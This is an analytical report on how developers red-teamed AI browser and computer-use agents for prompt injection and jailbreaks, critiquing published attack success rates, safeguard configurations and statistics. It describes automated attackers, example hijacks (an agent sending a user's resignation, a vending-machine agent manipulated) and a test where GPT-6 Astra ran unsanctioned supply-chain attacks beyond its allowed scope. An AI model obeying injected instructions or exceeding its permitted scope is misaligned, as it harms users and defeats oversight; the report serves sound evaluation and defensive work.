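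These are good reasons to test early and not to repeat the whole exercise before every release, but they don't justify leaving out a short final check. Rerunning seven known attacks on the release version should take far less work than discovering them did, and the developer can report the outcome in one sentence, such as "We repeated all seven attacks on the launch version of 17 July, and none succeeded." The developer would also learn of any attack that still worked before its customers did.

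OpenAI ran regression tests on GPT-6 Astra, repeating jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and also ran new rounds of automated red teaming. In one set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train the model. This helps to distinguish general resistance from familiarity with one attacker's methods. But the jailbreak scores are for the main model without its production safeguards, so they don't replace a final test of the complete product.

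### Operator and its new model

OpenAI's staff attacked a version of Operator with no safeguards, and external testers attacked one with an initial set of safeguards. OpenAI added more in response to the external testers' findings, so the launched product had more protection than the version those testers had attacked.

That order is sensible, and it suggests that if OpenAI had published the external testers' results as a rate, they would have made the launched product look worse than it was. But more safeguards don't guarantee better protection against every attack, and OpenAI didn't report that any outsider attacked the final combination. It also didn't say which safeguards were in the first set, so readers can't tell whether the prompt injection monitor was active during the external tests.

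Four months later, OpenAI replaced the model. In the addendum for o3 Operator, OpenAI said it had kept the same layered approach to safety and had trained the new model with the same product-specific data and techniques as the old one. The prompt injection monitor, which OpenAI called the primary layer of defence, was unchanged. OpenAI reported rerunning earlier evaluations and manually reviewing nine scenarios for leaks of private data, but it reported no new human red teaming of the combined product.

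| Test | Operator based on GPT-4o | Operator based on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Refuses harmless requests (lower is better) | 30% | 13% |
| Susceptible to known prompt injections (lower is better) | 23% | 20% |

Most of these results are encouraging, but the prompt injection result is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. The set for the original model contained 31 scenarios, so three percentage points is a difference of about one scenario. The scenarios had also all worked on older versions of the GPT-4o-based model. Rerunning them cannot reveal attacks that would have failed on those versions but work on a new model, which could be vulnerable to such attacks even if it resists every scenario in the old set.

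Leaving the monitor unchanged is easier to defend. It examines screenshots, so it should recognise the same injections in May as it did in January, whichever model is using the browser. This assumes that attackers keep writing the same injections. But people trying to divert a reasoning model may write different ones, and the monitor was scored on attacks that testers had made for the old model.

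OpenAI also seems to have mixed up two versions in the addendum. On StrongREJECT, an academic set of jailbreaks, it lists a score of 0.97 for o3 Operator and 0.37 for the GPT-4o-based Operator. In the January card, 0.37 was the score for plain GPT-4o, and Operator's was 0.66. OpenAI may have copied the number from the wrong column, although a rerun could have produced the same figure by chance. If it was a copying error, the new model's advantage is much smaller than it appears in the addendum. Even 0.66 may not be comparable with 0.97, because the January score counted only the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each prompt, and the measure is labeled differently in the addendum.

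Results for o3 don't automatically apply to o3 Operator either. o3 Operator responded safely to 92% of one group of requests for personal data, compared with 100% for o3. OpenAI had fine-tuned o3 Operator with extra safety data for computer use, but training for a new purpose can weaken behaviour that a model had already learned.

The API, the interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models, stayed on the version of Operator's model based on GPT-4o. Developers could use this version outside a browser and with their own system messages. OpenAI noted that it could no longer run some newer personal-data evaluations on the old Operator because its infrastructure had changed. The addendum did not cover use through the API, which gave the model the widest access.

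### Anthropic's outside tests

The US and UK institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the screen and cursor that computer use relies on. They found that jailbreaks often worked, which still matters for computer use because a model that gives harmful help in text when jailbroken is risky to build an agent on. The tests are much less informative about prompt injection through a web page that the model receives as an image.

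The institutes later tested several iterations of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, as UK AISI did with OpenAI's prototypes. Each finding applies only to the iteration that the institute attacked. To apply a finding to a released product, readers need to know which iteration the product used and what Anthropic changed between that iteration and the one tested.

### Tests with the safeguards off

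A result from an unusual configuration can be useful if the testers state the configuration clearly. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack systems outside the scope of a cybersecurity exercise. According to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system.

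Astra completed a supply chain attack, which harms users by tampering with software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

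The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released product would do this, because that also depends on how often the classifiers miss an attack of this kind and how often real work resembles the exercise. In the test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A person might have refused, and Astra might then have stopped. The institute also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

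Even so, the test shows that the classifiers are needed. It also complicates OpenAI's comparison of the two models, which found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse when someone asks it to break into a system. Any claim that Astra is "better aligned" therefore needs to specify the setting in which alignment was measured.

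The instructions given to an agent are also part of the configuration. In cyber tests that UK AISI ran in July 2026, the classifiers were off and the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but nobody told them how they could use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI reported that the institute considered the missing guidance a possible contributing cause. The same model might have produced a different result with clearer instructions.

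UK AISI was equally explicit in December 2026, when it tested whether models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results therefore don't reflect performance in public deployment. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further conditions that AISI disclosed, including that no human or AI team responded to the attack and that a router error gave the models an easier start than intended.

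That error shows that testers can be wrong about their own configuration. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations. It had set up the original runs incorrectly, and it corrected the scores 19 days after publishing the card. Both organisations could correct their mistakes because they knew what the setup should have been. Outsiders cannot notice such a mistake when a developer never publishes the setup.

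The table below gives the configurations for the main tests. "Not stated" in the last column means the developer or tester didn't report a new attack on the repaired version.

| Tester and product | Version | Safeguards on | Tools on | Retested after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, Operator | Model before launch | None | Internet access | Not stated for the same attacks |
| External testers, Operator | Version before launch | First set only | Internet access, sometimes mock sites | Not stated |
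| OpenAI, o3 Operator | New model based on o3 | Monitor unchanged, most scores for the model alone | Browser, no terminal | No new human red teaming reported |
| US and UK institutes, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model before release | Version before release | Command line and file editors, no screen | Not stated |
| 16 biosafety specialists, ChatGPT agent | Pre-deployment web version | Safety training and early monitors | Yes, including browsing | Not stated, though OpenAI reran some prompts on the model alone |
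| FAR.AI, ChatGPT agent | Not stated | Several layers, versions not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK AISI, ChatGPT agent | o3 first, early versions of the agent later | Prototypes, some switched off, bans off | Varied, up to the whole product | Yes between rounds, not stated for the seven attacks on the launched agent |
| Cybersecurity organisations, ChatGPT agent | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
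| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Model before release | Cyber classifiers off | Simulated | Not applicable, since the test measured behaviour and not a repair |

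## How resistance to prompt injection was measured

In January 2025 OpenAI measured Operator's resistance to prompt injection with a fixed set of 31 scenarios. By July 2026 it had trained a model to attack its other models, and Anthropic had also moved from fixed cases to automated attackers that adjust to their target. Published attack success rates mostly fell over those eighteen months, but they are hard to compare because the attacks became stronger as the agents did. At least twice, an Anthropic model with an attack success rate close to zero did badly once the company used stronger attacks.

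### Operator's 31 scenarios

OpenAI limited the Operator set to cases that a program could score, which restricted what the set could test. According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an OpenAI paper from the month before, prompt injection is hard to test automatically because an attacker's goal may be anything the user doesn't want, even a reply in another language, and no single grader covers every goal.

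Across OpenAI's 31 test scenarios, the model was susceptible in 62% of cases with no mitigations and 47% with written instructions added. The final model, which had also been through safety training, was susceptible in 23%. That is about 7 scenarios, and with a sample this small the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 40%. Neither 62% nor 47% corresponds to a whole number of scenarios, so OpenAI may have run each one several times and averaged the results, but it didn't publish the number of runs.

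The 23% figure could overstate or understate the risk. Every scenario had already defeated an older version of the model, so the set was harder than a random sample of hostile web pages. OpenAI also reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught. But OpenAI had been able to study these attacks while improving the model, so new attacks could succeed more than 23% of the time.

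The same problem affects the monitor's score. The monitor caught 76 of the 77 red-team attempts, a recall of 99%, and missed only a borderline case that Operator itself ignored. Before OpenAI spent a day updating it for the latest discoveries, its recall was 79%, which is the more useful number for a user worried about new attacks.

Even the 79% figure may overstate how well the monitor catches new attacks. If half the attacks in that measurement were old ones that the monitor already caught, it caught only 58% of the new ones. OpenAI didn't publish the mix of old and new attacks. The 77 attempts may also include many variations on a few ideas, which would make them much less informative than 77 separate tests.

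OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as many injections as possible, even though this caused some false alarms. The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real injection, users would see about 34 false warnings for each correct one, and people who see mostly false warnings tend to click past them.

### ChatGPT agent did worse on data theft

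For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI grouped the attacks by the attacker's goal. The text-browser test used synthetic examples, and the visual-browser tests drew on scenarios from red teaming. The percentages below are the share of cases in which the model resisted the attack.

| Test | Operator based on GPT-4o | Operator based on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | Not given | Not given | 99.5% |
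| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent did best on the synthetic examples and worst on the attack that would do the most damage, which told it to find sensitive data and send it out. It complied with that attack in a third of cases, compared with a quarter for o3 Operator. OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that injections could have more impact on ChatGPT agent than on earlier products because it could use more tools at once. The company printed the older scores beside the new ones but didn't explain the decline.

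The decline may not have been real. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or attempts. If each model was tested on a separate sample of 100 cases, a gap of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. A gap that size would need about 250 cases per model to be significant at the usual 95% level, and the two-point gap on data already in the conversation would need thousands.

OpenAI stated that these results cover only the model's behaviour, without the monitors, confirmations and other defences around it. The rate for the whole product was therefore probably lower than a third, but OpenAI published no end-to-end score for prompt injection that would show how much lower. It also reported that the agent almost always asked for confirmation before a financial transaction. However, it measured this as a protection against the agent's own mistakes, and a model that has accepted an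 attacker's instructions may not ask as reliably.

### Stronger attacks on Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's August 2025 post *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports the results of 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. All the tests used "autonomous mode", in which the agent asks for approval less often, so a user who approved each risky action had more protection than these tests measured.

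On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the new safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic didn't give the number of cases, but 35.7% is 5 out of 14, so there may have been as few as 14. With zero successes in 14 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

In November 2025 Anthropic tested the extension again with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The safeguards from the August launch had cut the attack success rate by more than half in that month's tests, but against this attacker they reduced it only from 13.8% to 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% on the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguards may have fitted the August test cases too closely, but this is only a guess, because the models and attacks also differed.

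Improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", and its later tests supported that warning. When the extension became generally available in 2026, Anthropic reported results on a new set of attacks from professional red-teamers. These attacks had a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 17.6% without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025.

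The reported rate for what seems to be the same model with the same safeguards rose from 1.4% to 16.7%. Some of the increase may come from the method, since Anthropic had also switched to a different grader and turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. But neither seems likely to explain a twelvefold increase. More likely, the November safeguards worked well against the attacks Anthropic knew about but hardly at all against better ones.

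The newer defences did far better on the new set. Without safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded, and with them none did. The safeguards included probes, which scan web content before the model acts on it, and a classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's request. With both in place, the only successes Anthropic reported against its newest models were 0.3% of attacks on Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. These are good results, but they may not hold against newer attacks, as the 1.4% rate in November also looked good at the time.

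### Rates by surface and number of attempts

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, separated results by type of work, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. OpenAI had published Operator's prompt injection rates a year earlier, although VentureBeat, in praising Anthropic's breakdown, claimed that for years "no one quantified" the problem. The breakdown was a more important advance than publishing rates at all, because the same model could look invulnerable in one type of work and very weak in another.

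Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. In coding, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts at each goal. In computer use, where the model operated a screen and cursor, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended thinking, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%. Anthropic argued that real attacks would probably succeed less often, because the agent could always find the injection in these simplified scenarios.

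Because no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in the previous version of the computer-use test, Anthropic and Gray Swan developed a stronger attacker. The new attacker succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time with a single attempt and in 78.6% of scenarios with 200 attempts, so the earlier 0% mostly reflected a weak attacker.

For browser use, Anthropic ran 389 scenarios with ten attempts each. The previous safeguards let an attack through in one scenario and the updated ones in three, but the updated ones produced 15 times fewer false alarms in ordinary use. Many users would accept that trade, but a developer that reported only attack success rates would have good reason to reject it.

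Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 gives a success rate of 0.56% per attempt in coding without safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, which fell to four scenarios with probes on. Gray Swan had optimised the attacker against earlier models, so one optimised against Opus 5 might have succeeded more often.

The browser test in the same card used attacks from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. It ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product with browser access. Attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 11 environments without safeguards and in none with "auto mode", the strongest set of safeguards. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 129 environments means attacks would succeed in at most about 2.3% of similar environments.

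Anthropic left out the middle setting, Cowork with probes but without auto mode. It said it wanted to compare the model without safeguards to its safest configuration, but it also said that Cowork never runs without safeguards. Neither column therefore shows results for Cowork as customers use it when auto mode is off.

Users may see only the most favorable of these numbers. Anthropic's help page claims an attack success rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8. This seems to be the browser result with auto mode, where one of 1,290 attempts succeeded. That is also one of 129 environments, or 0.8%. Both rates are correct, but users would want to know which one they are reading.

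### Google's optional protection

Google treated prompt injection as a main risk of computer use but left more of the protection to its customers. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists it among three risks that the company trained the model to handle, and refers readers to the model card for details. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* reports results on Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager, two benchmarks of how well an agent completes tasks on websites. A high score on either is not evidence that an agent resists attacks, and a more capable agent may carry out an attacker's instructions more competently.

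Google had been using automated attackers since at least May 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) described generating injections aimed at sensitive information and training Gemini to ignore them. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes similar training for that later model, and an optional safeguard that stops a task when it detects an injection. Google's developer documentation, *Computer use*, also lists detection as opt-in. The tested configuration therefore matters, because a rate measured with detection on wouldn't apply to a company that hadn't turned it on.

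### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI took automated attacks further with Atlas, its browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to attack the agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards success over many trials. Before committing to an attack, the model could test it in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack, repeating the process several times.

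OpenAI's attacker could see the agent's reasoning, which gave it a considerable advantage over outside attackers, who can't. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in reports from outsiders, and it could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

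However, OpenAI didn't publish how often the attacks worked before or after the update, how many it tried, or whether the attacker could find new ones against the retrained agent. In the post, it argued that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. The post is good evidence that OpenAI was searching hard for attacks and fixing what it found, but a user can't tell from it how safe Atlas was.

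OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*, published on 15 July 2026, describes an attacker model trained by "self-play", in which it and a group of defending models improve by competing. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still completing the user's task. The requirement to complete the task matters because an agent can resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

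OpenAI compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human red-teamers, using its own copy of a public red-teaming challenge and scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks.

Both claims could be true, since automated attackers improved quickly in the time between them. But the 84% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say how many attempts the automated attacker or the human attackers made. A program that makes a thousand attempts per scenario can beat a person who makes ten, even if each of its attempts is no more likely to succeed.

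GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a close simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The sample was small and covered only one machine, but unlike most of the other tests, this one targeted a complete working product.

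### The GPT-5.6 figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) originally reported prompt injection results only for known attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of the attacks delivered through connectors, compared with 65% for GPT-5.1. Sol resisted 91% of stronger versions aimed at search and function-calling (the model's use of outside software). A perfect score on known attacks is reassuring as a regression test, but the test can't measure further improvement.

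On 3 August 2026 OpenAI added results from GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Only the second figure measures prompt injection as defined here, because in a direct attack the user is the attacker. OpenAI had already announced the 0.05% figure in July, but using it to estimate the risk to an agent's user would understate that risk by a factor of about 75.

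Each rate is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, but OpenAI didn't state how many attempts or scenarios there were. GPT-Red controlled only one message in each attempt, so it had less control over what the agent read than an attacker who can plant text in several emails and a shared document.

OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red finished its own training first and then generated attacks for the new model to learn from. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes GPT-Red a poor test of the result, because GPT-5.6 had been trained against it. OpenAI measured the rates in environments it had held out of training, which partly addresses this problem, but fully addressing it would require testing with a different attacker.

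Anthropic's Opus 5 card includes results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US government institutes and several developers. It covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 human-written attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. If training against GPT-Red had made Sol much more resistant to attacks in general, the gap should have been larger.

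The three GPT-5.6 models even change places depending on the test.

| Model | Resisted known attacks on search and function-calling (higher is better) | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per attempt (lower is better) | Gray Swan attacks, success within 15 attempts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 91.0% | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 94.6% | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 89.7% | 2.94% | 43.9% |

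Luna, the smallest of the three models, looks best against GPT-Red and worst against the Gray Swan attacks. Training against GPT-Red may have made all three similarly resistant to attacks like GPT-Red's, while they still differed in their resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in the comparison, and it tested OpenAI's models through public access points that may have had extra safeguards, but neither fact easily explains why the order reversed.

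The August figures also went out of date quickly for some users. OpenAI published the GPT-Red results on 3 August. According to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT switched to a newer Sol three days later, while Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and ChatGPT Work kept the July version.

The next table lists the main results and the conditions needed to interpret them. "Model" in the fourth column means that the product's other safeguards were off or that the developer described a test of the model alone.

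| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Size and attempts | What was tested | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Not stated | 31 scenarios, attempts not stated | Model | 23% |
| ChatGPT agent, active data theft, July 2025 | Based on red-team scenarios | Not stated | Model | 33% |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | Anthropic's red teaming | 123 cases, attempts not stated | Product in autonomous mode | 11.2% |
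| Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Automated attacker | 100 attempts per environment | Model with improved safeguards | 1.4% of attempts that reached the model |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, February 2026 | Shade | 200 attempts per scenario | Model with safeguards | 57.1% of scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser, July 2026 | Professional red-teamers | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Cowork with auto mode | None |
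| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect, August 2026 | GPT-Red | Not stated | Model | 3.77% of attempts |

### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At Sol's attack success rate of 3.77%, that chance is 17% after five attempts, 54% after 20 and 98% after 100.

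Real attempts are not independent, and several published results show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from a Gray Swan benchmark covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Opus 4.6, and the computer-use rates are from tests with extended thinking and no safeguards.

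| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. This is clearest for Opus 5, where a rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one scenario. In each of the other 13, Shade failed all 200 attempts, and more attempts of the same kind would probably have failed too. When each scenario has its own fixed success rate, applying the formula to the average rate never gives a result below the true average. For an attacker who doesn't learn,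 54% is therefore the highest average success rate that 20 attempts at Sol could reach, and the true figure may be much lower.

Attackers can choose the scenarios where a model is weakest. In the one scenario where Opus 5 was weak, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with an average close to half a percent across all scenarios. An attacker who knew about that scenario would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Detection can reduce their chances, since a monitor that detects one attempt may prevent the next.

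Attackers can also get many attempts from a single injection. As Anthropic points out, one injection on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of obeying, about 100 will obey on average. This average holds even if the agents' failures are strongly correlated, as they would be if most of them ran the same model. In that case, most injections would probably affect almost no agents, and a few would affect thousands.

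## What was not tested, and whether the documents said so

The attack success rates above cover only the attacks and tools that developers chose to test. For the rest, developers stated a limit, switched a feature off before launch, withheld details for security reasons, or wrote nothing. Readers can allow for a stated limit, and attackers can't exploit a feature that is off. Readers have to trust a developer that withholds details. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because the developer may not have run a test or may have run one without reporting it.

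### The limit OpenAI stated for Operator

As OpenAI acknowledged in the Operator card, telling external testers to avoid real harm meant that their findings might miss the worst cases.

Stopping a test early can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. If a tester stops the agent just before it transfers money, the test shows that the agent would have attempted the transfer, but not whether the bank would have blocked it, which would make the real danger smaller. The test also doesn't show what a criminal would do next with an agent that is still logged in to the account, which would make the danger larger. The mock sites that some testers built add to the uncertainty, since a page put together in an afternoon may look more suspicious to the model than a real shop that an attacker has tampered with.

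Even so, OpenAI reported this limit well. It explained the reason for the limit and responded by releasing Operator first to a small group whose use it could monitor closely.

In the original PDF of the card, OpenAI also said it planned to offer Operator's model to outside developers through its API. It warned that this "introduces new attack vectors" because developers could give the model control of a whole computer. Readers therefore knew in January 2025 that the browser tests would not cover the API.

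### Features that OpenAI restricted at launch

Switching off a feature that a developer hasn't tested thoroughly protects users better than any disclosure would. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent's memory.

The limits on memory and the terminal were provisional, and OpenAI wrote that it might also revisit "watch mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email and banking, when the user looks away. Revisiting watch mode could mean removing a safeguard that was part of the launch. OpenAI was open about this, but after any such change the card would no longer match the product.

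The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records in one field that memory was disabled at launch, and in another that the agent can access chat history and stored memories. The second field may reflect a later change or a description of ChatGPT in general. The card doesn't show which, because it is dated July 2025 and has no later notes. If OpenAI did turn memory on, a dated line in the card with the result of a new data theft test would have been enough to disclose the change.

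### The case for withholding details

OpenAI withheld attack details from the ChatGPT agent card and said its list of defences against prompt injection was incomplete, so a defence missing from the card may still be in the product.

Developers have strong reasons to keep techniques secret. A developer could also argue that even naming the tools it hadn't tested would help attackers choose what to target.

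Naming an untested tool probably helps customers more than attackers. Attackers can see from the product's menus that it has connectors, and they can try them with little effort. A company deciding whether to connect its employees' mailboxes would have to hire a red team to find out what the developer could have told it. But the developer has good reason to keep a known weakness quiet until there is a patch.

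OpenAI could have published more about prompt injection without describing techniques. Five months before the ChatGPT agent card, it listed the goals of five kinds of prompt injection against deep research, with the number of samples and the success rate for each. The ChatGPT agent card gave the number of submissions, partial vulnerabilities and universal attacks from biological testing, where a leaked method could do far more harm. For prompt injection, OpenAI could similarly have reported which tools testers attacked, how many distinct attacks worked and how many still worked at launch.

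### Which of ChatGPT agent's tools the tests covered

The human red teaming OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent covered only biological risk and prompt injection. It did not test whether the agent would help a user run a scam, impersonate someone or harass a former partner.

Automated evaluations filled part of this gap. ChatGPT agent refused privacy-invasive tasks 98.5% of the time and forbidden financial tasks, such as gambling, 97% of the time. OpenAI had published scores for how often both versions of Operator refused to carry out illicit activities, but it published no such score for ChatGPT agent, which could do more than Operator. The card's scores for illicit requests come from tests of what the model would write, not what it would do.

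The coverage of individual tools is also uneven.

| Tool or feature | Share of prompt injections resisted | Other reported tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text browser | 99.5% | Biological red teaming included web browsing |
| Visual browser | 67% to 95%, depending on the attacker's goal | Biological red teaming included web browsing |
| Terminal | No score | Coding and hacking exercises, which measured capability |
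| Connectors | No score | None that mentions them |
| Memory | No score | None, since it was off at launch |

The missing score for connectors matters most, because OpenAI said a prompt injection could steal data from them. The closest results concern the agent's own mistakes. The agent always asked the user before editing permissions, such as those on documents in cloud storage, but OpenAI didn't report whether the agent reached those documents through a connector or a browser.

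Each published score also covers a single browser, although OpenAI had warned about the combination of tools. The card gives no score for attacks that involve two tools, such as one that begins on a web page and ends in a user's Google Drive.

The cybersecurity organisations that OpenAI hired may have tried this. OpenAI's parallel internal testing focused on data theft, and connectors were an obvious target, so it would be surprising if nobody attacked them. The gap is probably more in the reporting than in the testing. But because OpenAI withheld the details, readers can't tell whether a tool passed a hard test or wasn't tested at all.

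### Computer use in the API

OpenAI opened Operator's model to selected API developers on 11 March 2025, 47 days after it published the Operator card. *New tools for building agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI did more safety evaluations and red teaming because the model could now work on a computer's operating system, and it refers readers to the updated card. The web version of the card has a new section dated 11 March, but the January PDF has only the earlier warning.

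The new red teaming covered jailbreaks, harmful mistakes outside a browser, and cases where the model failed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI concluded that its existing safeguards helped, but that the model could still make mistakes and developers could still misuse it. OpenAI gave no counts or rates.

Prompt injection is missing from that list, even though OpenAI warned in the same section that the API would expose the model to more injections and make a successful one more damaging. OpenAI did not say how much the risk had increased. It carried over Operator's check for prompt injections, but it had measured that check on attempts from the Operator red teaming and published no score for how well the check worked elsewhere on a computer.

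OpenAI was more precise about reliability. The model completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of work on ordinary operating systems where people complete 72.4%, and scored 87% on WebVoyager, which tests browsing. OpenAI recommended human oversight outside the browser and gave developers a tool for isolating the agent from the rest of the computer. Despite the missing numbers, this is the better of the two disclosures here about a later feature, because OpenAI reported new tests on the day of the release, in the document where readers would look for them.

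### Deep research before and after its card

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its Pro plan. The list of limitations in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) covers invented facts, difficulty telling rumours from authoritative information, and formatting errors, but not prompt injection. A day after the launch, OpenAI added a paragraph to the post saying that it had tested the model, rated it "Medium" risk, and would publish a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan.

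OpenAI kept that promise on 25 February, when it published the card and gave all Plus users access. For the 23 days before that, Pro users had little information beyond the one paragraph. OpenAI used the time for further human and automated testing of selected risks, but it didn't separate those results in the card from the ones it had before launch. Readers can't tell how much OpenAI knew when the first customers started using the product.

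The card's prompt injection evaluation also left out data theft. OpenAI named two possible harms, wrong answers and stolen data, but all five kinds of attack in the evaluation were designed to change the answer, for example by making it recommend a website. The card's samples add up to 48 successes in 1,147 attacks (4.2%) before OpenAI's mitigations and 2 in 1,166 (0.2%) afterwards. To prevent data theft, OpenAI relied mainly on a rule that stopped the agent from opening or constructing arbitrary web addresses, but it published no test of that rule.

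The low rates for changed answers say little about theft, which ChatGPT agent later resisted less often than irrelevant instructions.

In February, deep research could read only the public web and whatever the user had typed or uploaded, so there was less to steal. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that users would later be able to connect private sources. GitHub came first, and OneDrive and SharePoint followed a week later (Neowin, *Following GitHub, OpenAI rolls out OneDrive and SharePoint connector for ChatGPT*). OpenAI's release note of 4 June 2025, reproduced in devicebase's *Connectors in beta for deep research (Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu)* (2025), lists eleven services, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and Teams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT access to cloud-based documents and third-party research tools* (2025) reported that OpenAI also added support for the Model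 Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools.

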